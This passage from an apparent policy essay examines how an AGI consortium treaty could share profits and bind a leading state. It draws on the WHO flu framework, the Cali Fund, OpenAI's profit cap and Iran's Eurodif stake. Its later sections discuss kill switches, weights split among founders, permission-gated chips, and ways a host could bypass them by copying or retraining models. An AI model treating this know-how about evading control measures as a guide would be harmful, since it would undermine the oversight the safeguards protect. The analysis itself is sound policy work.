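Each payment might look reasonable by itself, and nobody has hidden any money. Tax authorities have the same problem with multinational companies. They usually require affiliates to charge each other what unrelated companies would, but if nobody else rents out data centres secure enough for AGI, there is no market price to compare with. The treaty could cap deductible costs at a fixed share of revenue, as many oil contracts do. With a cap of 60%, at least $400 billion would count as profit in every row, so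 the reserve would get at least $40 billion.

Accounting rules alone don't solve the problem of reinvestment. If the consortium had to spread the cost of each training run over two years, it would deduct $125 billion in the first year and show a $125 billion profit. In the second year it would deduct half of the old run and half of a new one, and the profit would be zero again. Reinvestment may be legitimate, since a better model may earn more later, but people whose shares pay them only dividends could wait a very long time for any money.

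A royalty on revenue avoids all this, as the last column shows, but it can deter use. Suppose a service for village schools costs $2 per pupil to run and sells for $2.05. A 10% share of the profit would take half a cent, while a 5% royalty would take about 10 cents. The seller would then lose money on every pupil and either raise the price to $2.11 or stop serving the schools. The customers who lose access are those who pay barely more than the running cost, and they are mostly poor. The treaty should therefore exempt sales near running cost.

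Sellers can evade royalties too, though with more effort. The contractor could sell AGI and data storage as a $100 package and attribute $60 of the price to storage. It could also use the model to design its own drugs and sell no AGI at all. A charge on the computing hours it uses itself would cover that case. The best rule is probably a modest royalty, which guarantees some income, plus a share of the profit with a cap on deductions.

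### Collecting it

An auditor needs to see the contracts with affiliates as well as the accounts. The auditor can also compare reported sales with server logs, which record how much work the model did and for whom. The countries that receive the money should appoint the auditor, since they lose money if the figures are wrong. The consortium should also publish what it pays each affiliate. These totals wouldn't reveal how the model works, but they would let a rival company point out that it could supply the same service for less.

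Escrow means a neutral party holds money until agreed conditions are met. Customers could pay an independent bank, which would send 5% to the reserve before passing the rest to the consortium. The recipients would then not depend on the consortium's willingness to pay. This suits a royalty better than a share of profit, because a bank can count receipts but can't easily tell whether an expense such as rent is too high. For a profit share, the bank could hold back an estimate and settle the difference after the audit.

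Disputes about the sums could go to arbitration. Under the 1958 New York Convention, courts in more than 170 countries enforce arbitrators' awards, with limited exceptions. That works well against a company with assets in many countries. But states can often plead immunity, and officials in Virginia won't seize a data centre to enforce a foreign award if the American government objects.

The consortium can also suspend access. A licensee that stops paying could lose access to the newest model after one month and to everything except essential services after three. Suspension is quick and costs the consortium little, unlike the exclusion from all AI-related trade in the Intelsat for AGI plan, but it doesn't work against the country that has the servers.

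### Flu viruses and genetic data

Companies do mostly obey a sharing rule for influenza. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending samples of bird flu to WHO, complaining that foreign companies turned them into vaccines that Indonesians couldn't afford. WHO's members responded by adopting the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in 2011. A WHO network of laboratories collects flu viruses and supplies them to manufacturers. Under the framework, the companies that use the network together owe about $28 million a year, an amount set at half of its running costs.

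A vaccine manufacturer that wants samples of viruses with pandemic potential also signs a contract with WHO and chooses at least two commitments from a list. For example, it can promise to donate at least 10% of its pandemic vaccine as it produces the doses, or to reserve 10% for WHO at an affordable price. GSK and Sanofi are among the manufacturers that have signed, and WHO has collected most of the yearly payments.

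The payments are small for a multibillion-dollar industry, and the companies need new samples regularly because flu viruses keep changing. The promises to supply vaccine are less certain than the payments. The last flu pandemic was in 2009, so no company has had to deliver, and a government that wanted the doses for its own people could ban exports. Another weakness is that the framework covers physical viruses, which matter less as scientists learn to work from published genetic sequences.

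The Cali Fund shows how little companies can end up paying for something that is already public. Governments created the fund at the 2024 UN biodiversity conference to collect money from companies that use genetic data from plants, animals and microbes. It asks for 1% of a company's profit or 0.1% of its revenue, and its designers said it might raise $1 billion a year. By October 2026, twenty months after it opened, it had received $7,085, according to The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026). That total, about $4 for every $1 million it would have received at $1 billion a year, came from three small firms, the largest of which gave $5,000.

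A lack of companies that could pay does not explain the shortfall. Makowska Curran (2026) identified 21,690 eligible firms and estimated that they would contribute $3.6 billion a year with full participation, or about $0.9 billion with realistic voluntary participation. Voluntary schemes usually start slowly, according to a summary from LSE, but $7,085 is low even for a slow start.

Companies can download the data whether they pay or not, and no country has a law that rewards them for paying. Juliette Landry of the French think tank IDDRI told AFP that a company may well ask why it should contribute when its competitors don't. Some firms worry about having to pay again under national laws, and the drug industry's international federation disputes the fund's assumptions about how companies use the data. Emails obtained by Carbon Brief show that the British government invited AstraZeneca to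 be a "frontrunner", but the company didn't take up the offer.

Letting companies choose the formula would weaken the fund even if they did pay. The profit-based and revenue-based rates produce the same payment for a company with a profit margin of 10%. A drug company with $50 billion of revenue and $12.5 billion of profit would owe $125 million based on profit but $50 million based on revenue, and would presumably choose the revenue-based rate. A loss-making company would choose the profit-based rate and owe nothing.

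Governments approved all the major texts at the biodiversity conference in Yerevan in October 2026, according to Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026). The president's draft decision on the fund, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, keeps the rates and supports annual certificates for companies that pay them, but leaves the certificates' legal effect for later work. It also includes a detailed formula for distributing the money before the next conference, in 2028, if the fund reaches $150 million. The fund has about 1/21,000 of that amount.

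### OpenAI's profit cap

When OpenAI set up a profit-making company under its nonprofit in 2019, it limited the returns of its first investors to 100 times what they put in. Somebody who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit, whose mission is to benefit humanity. The Economist reported in 2023 that a rule change would raise the cap by 20% a year from 2025, doubling it about every four years.

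In October 2025 OpenAI abolished the cap. Microsoft received 27% of the new company, worth around $135 billion, and kept access to OpenAI's technology, including AGI models, until 2032 (Fortune, 2025). The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept formal control and received 26%. It also received a warrant, which entitles it to more shares only if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

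A simplified example shows what the nonprofit gave up. Suppose the investors' caps added up to $2 trillion. If the company eventually paid its owners $1 trillion, the nonprofit would get nothing under the cap and $260 billion from a 26% stake. If it paid out $20 trillion, the nonprofit would get $18 trillion under the cap and $5.2 trillion from the stake. The stake is better for the nonprofit if payouts stay below about $2.7 trillion, but much worse in the extreme outcomes that OpenAI designed the cap for. The warrant would narrow the gap, but OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares it would bring.

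The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz was scathing about the restructure in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, and thought the nonprofit might never benefit from the warrant. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* describes the dispute over the price. Mowshowitz thought a fair exchange would have left the nonprofit with more than half of the shares, while OpenAI said the warrant would protect the nonprofit if the company became enormously valuable.

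A foundation's stake in an AI company does not benefit anyone outside the company until the foundation puts it to use. At the end of 2025 the OpenAI Foundation held shares worth about $140.2 billion and rights to further shares worth $26.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). It made about $41 million in grants that year, or 25 cents for every $1,000 it held. That is a poor guide to future grants, because the restructuring was only two months old and a large block of private shares is hard to sell.

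OpenAI's profit cap failed because the people it was meant to benefit had no contract they could sue to enforce. The nonprofit's directors could agree on humanity's behalf to remove it, and they were under pressure to do so because SoftBank could cut a planned investment by up to $20 billion if OpenAI didn't restructure by the end of 2025. OpenAI also had to satisfy the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who obtained concessions on control and safety but didn't insist on keeping the cap. An AGI consortium that promised something to "all humanity" would need to name a body that could enforce the promise and didn't depend on the consortium's investors for money.

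### Iran's stake in Eurodif

Iran had both a contract and equity in a strategic plant. In 1973 France and its partners founded Eurodif to enrich uranium for power stations. Iran invested through a French-Iranian company that owned 25% of Eurodif. Iran owned 40% of that company, so its indirect stake in Eurodif was 10%. Each partner could take enriched uranium in proportion to its capital. The plant would eventually supply about a hundred reactors, so Iran's share was enough for about ten. Iran also lent the French Atomic Energy Commission $1 billion in 1974 and paid $180 million in advance for enrichment in 1977, according to Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment*.

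Iran never received any uranium, but it broke the contract before its first delivery was due in January 1981. Genton (1980) told the French Senate in *Rapport fait au nom de la Commission des Affaires étrangères* that Iran had renounced its purchases in June 1979, a few months after its revolution, and had stopped meeting its obligations as a shareholder. Iranian officials have still often cited the lack of deliveries as proof that foreign suppliers are unreliable.

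Eurodif estimated its loss at more than 9 billion francs. It began arbitration and, in October 1979, obtained a freeze on the $1 billion that the French Atomic Energy Commission owed Iran. One issue in the litigation was whether Iran had given up its state immunity by agreeing to arbitration (*Islamic Republic of Iran and Others v. Société Eurodif and Others*, 1980). France repaid $330 million of the debt under an agreement reached in late 1986, according to MEES's *Financial and Banking News*.

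By 1991 Iran wanted the uranium after all. The Los Angeles Times' *Iranian Request for Uranium Brings Talks With France to a Halt* reported that a last-minute request for it held up the final settlement that July. France maintained that the contract had expired in 1990. Under the settlement reached at the end of the year, Iran got back a total of $1.6 billion for its loan and the interest. American prices had risen about 2.8-fold since 1974, so this bought a good deal less than the original $1 billion would have then. The French Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2007) explained that Iran kept its shares but had no right to uranium or technology. By 2007, UN sanctions had also frozen its dividends.

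Genton's report also lists what France gained by having the plant on its own soil. French firms won about 75% of the orders. France could protect its secret technology more easily, and it avoided the political risks of depending on a plant abroad, which its partners had to accept. French courts could freeze the repayments on Iran's loan, so even the loan turned out to be useful to France, though it might have looked like a source of influence over France. An ally that prepays for AGI and leaves the machines with the host would be in a similar position to Iran's.

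### Why some rules held

The flu framework worked because companies have to accept WHO's terms before they get the viruses. The Cali Fund, by contrast, asks companies to pay for something they already have. Possession also mattered in the Eurodif dispute, where France held the enriched uranium. France could return Iran's money without giving up anything else of value, but no court was going to make it hand over the uranium after the revolution.

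The amount of money at stake probably matters too. The flu payments are trivial for the companies, while OpenAI's cap could have cost its investors trillions, so the investors had far more reason to get rid of it. Four cases are too few to separate these causes, and none involved a technology as valuable as AGI.

A consortium would start with strong leverage over its customers, because they would need its permission every day to use the AGI. It would have the most difficulty enforcing the rules against a member that had the data centres, the engineers and a majority of the votes.

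### When one member no longer needs the others

Justen sets out the danger in *Sharing the AI Windfall*. Advanced AI might someday let the leading country break nearly all its commitments at little cost. A fuller version of the argument runs as follows:

1. A government keeps a costly promise only while breaking it would cost more.
2. Breaking an AGI treaty costs a member whatever the other members can then withhold from it or do to it.
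3. A member with a decisive lead in AGI needs nothing that the others can withhold, and can defend itself against anything they can do.
4. So breaking the treaty would cost that member nothing.
5. Keeping the treaty would still cost it something.
6. So it will break the treaty.
7. The other members can foresee this, so they should give nothing for its promise today.

The first premise is too cynical as a general claim. Governments also keep promises because courts order them to, officials refuse to break the law, or voters would be ashamed. But AGI could weaken those restraints. Today, a president who wanted to seize the project's data centres would need soldiers, engineers and civil servants to cooperate. If AI systems could do their work, fewer people would be able to block the seizure by refusing.

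The third premise depends on how large the lead is and how long it lasts. Justen's speculative examples are new weapons of mass destruction, enormous wealth, and technology that makes a country immune to nuclear strikes. A country with all of these might not need other countries, but one whose models are a year ahead still needs Dutch lithography machines and foreign customers, and has to worry about its rivals' missiles.

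The cost in the fifth premise may be tiny in financial terms, since a country that has become fifty times richer could easily spare 1% of its income. Sharing control would be a far greater sacrifice. The argument therefore casts more doubt on the allies' votes than on a modest payment to poor countries.

The seventh step goes too far. A promise with a 50% chance of being kept is worth about half as much as a certain one, and the allies can ask for more in return for cooperating. But Justen notes that if the other states merely believe the leader could defect without losing much, they may refuse a deal that would have been good for everyone, even if the leader would have kept its word.

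The other members are perhaps more likely to lose influence over the leader gradually than to be suddenly betrayed. Suppose the leader owes them 48 a year and would lose 60 a year in chips and trade if it stopped paying, so it pays. Three years later it has its own chip factories, and stopping would cost it only 15 a year. It can then ask for a new treaty in which it pays 15, without breaking the old one, and the others would be wise to accept.

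### Ways to bind the leader

Some proposals use ordinary methods, such as payment in stages, to limit how much each party has at risk. If the Netherlands ships lithography machines every quarter, and gets that quarter's payment and audit report before the next shipment, it can lose at most one quarter's machines. In Justen's version, China could halt its frontier programme without dismantling it, so that it could restart if the United States cheated. But the frontier moves quickly, so after a two-year halt China would restart far behind it.

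Staging also fails if most of the value arrives in one jump, because withholding the next shipment isn't a threat once the leader has AGI and no longer wants it. Justen also suggests that members put valuable resources in escrow and lose them if they defect. Under Intelsat for AGI, if annual profit were $1 trillion, owners other than the United States would get around $480 billion a year, so a deposit of $500 billion would cover about one year of non-payment. The deposit would have to be held somewhere the United States couldn't reach, which rules out dollars in an American bank.

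Spreading data centres across the members requires no new technology either. Urenco, a rival of Eurodif, operates under a treaty between its three partner countries, Britain, Germany and the Netherlands. It has enrichment plants in each, so none of them has to rely on a single host. Forethought would put half of the consortium's computing power in the United States, and its draft treaty puts the other half in "a Founding Member country or countries". The United States is a founding member, so the clause, read literally, would let it host everything.

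Even with better wording, keeping half of the project's computing capacity abroad may not give the allies much influence. Suppose the world has 100 units of capacity, 75 of them in the United States, and the project uses 10 units there and 10 abroad. An American government that broke away would lose the 10 units abroad, but it could take over as many as 65 more from its own companies. Dispersal therefore works much better if the treaty also limits the AI capacity that each member has outside the project.

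Forethought's shared kill switches would create a risk of unjustified shutdowns. If the leader of any of the nine founders can shut down the project, and each has a 1% chance a year of doing so by mistake or out of spite, the chance of at least one such shutdown is almost 9% a year. Requiring two leaders to agree would reduce it to about 0.3%, if they act independently. The threat of a shutdown also becomes less believable over time. Once hospitals and power grids in Germany rely on the model, a German chancellor will hesitate to turn it off.

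A kill switch that has to work against the country controlling the building depends on unproven technology. That country's engineers could rewire an ordinary switch. A stronger design would use chips that stop unless they receive a new coded permission every few days, but nobody has shown that such chips could resist a government with months to take them apart. The country could also copy the weights to other machines before anyone used the switch.

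Forethought proposes splitting the key to the encrypted weights so that any six of the nine founders can unlock them together, which should prevent that copying. The method dates from 1979 and is mathematically sound. It uses a type of curve that can be worked out from any six of its points, but five points give no information about where the curve crosses a given line. The consortium could use that crossing point as the key and give each founder a different point on the curve.

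A computer normally has to decrypt a model's weights to run it, and whoever has the computer may then be able to copy them. Methods exist for computing on data that stays encrypted, but they are far too slow for a frontier model. Some processors decrypt data only inside protected memory, but in 2025 academic researchers extracted keys from Intel and AMD systems of this kind with equipment that cost less than $1,000. Forethought proposes split weights only "if technically feasible". Even perfect custody would protect only one model, and a leader with the engineers and the training methods could build another.

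The draft treaty includes neither the kill switches nor the split weights. An ally that wants these safeguards should have them written in, along with a rule that no frontier model may run until independent engineers have tried and failed to bypass them.

The draft proposes constraining the AI's values so that it isn't loyal to a single country or person. An AI that refused to help its host break the treaty would be a more direct safeguard than any switch, because the host's advantage comes mainly from what the AI will do for it. This safeguard also depends on unproven technology. Developers can't yet verify a model's values with the confidence a treaty would need, and a host with the weights could try to retrain the model.

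If the consortium transfers benefits early and irrevocably, allies don't have to trust the leader to share them later. The consortium could pay allies in advance, help them build chip factories on their own soil, or give them the weights of older models. Suppose an ally with a 2% stake would receive $20 billion a year for ten years if the project succeeds. If the ally sees a 50% chance of success, and then a 50% chance that the United States keeps paying, the stake is worth $50 billion before any discount for delay, so the ally should prefer $60 billion now.

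But a leader can't take back an irrevocable transfer if the recipient misbehaves, and giving a rival chip factories could restart the race the consortium was meant to end. AGI profits also don't exist yet, so early payments have to come from existing budgets. A leader has more reason to make these payments to allies with something valuable to trade, such as lithography machines, than to poor countries. For poor countries, early spending on power lines, internet access and training would be more realistic, and a leader that changed its mind couldn't easily undo it.

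### Fixed terms and renegotiation

A weak country usually wants fixed terms, because it expects to have less bargaining power later. But nobody can foresee how AGI will develop, and a treaty that can't change may preserve a bad bargain. A promise of $10 billion a year would look generous if the project made $20 billion and insulting if it made $10 trillion. A fixed percentage adapts better, though it still preserves any unfairness in the original division.

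One change that worked was at Eurodif, where Italy had taken 25% of the company but delays to its nuclear programme left it with more uranium than it could use. Italy negotiated its share down to 16.25%, Genton reports, and its government then decided to join a convention on Eurodif that it had earlier refused to sign. Both sides could gain from that change. When only one side gains, as when a leader wants to pay less, the party that can most easily walk away will get most of what it asks for.

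The treaty could therefore make the payment to poor countries easier to raise than to cut. A simple majority might be enough to raise it, while a cut would need the consent of a body that represents those countries. That would protect the recipients as long as the leader still followed the treaty. It might also make the members more cautious at the start, since they would know that any increase was likely to be permanent. Allowing increases with a fixed end date would reduce that worry.

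Forethought favours interim terms partly to avoid locking in major decisions too early. Interim terms are sensible for technical matters such as the limit on outside training runs, but riskier for ownership and profit, because the allies would probably have less to bargain with after AGI.

Members could instead settle the permanent division of profit before the largest training run, while the project still needs their chips and money, and leave the other terms interim. If they can't agree by then, the treaty should at least specify what happens if later talks fail. Keeping the interim terms in force would suit the United States, which could then wait. If the reserve for other countries rose automatically by one percentage point for every year of delay, the United States would lose money by waiting.
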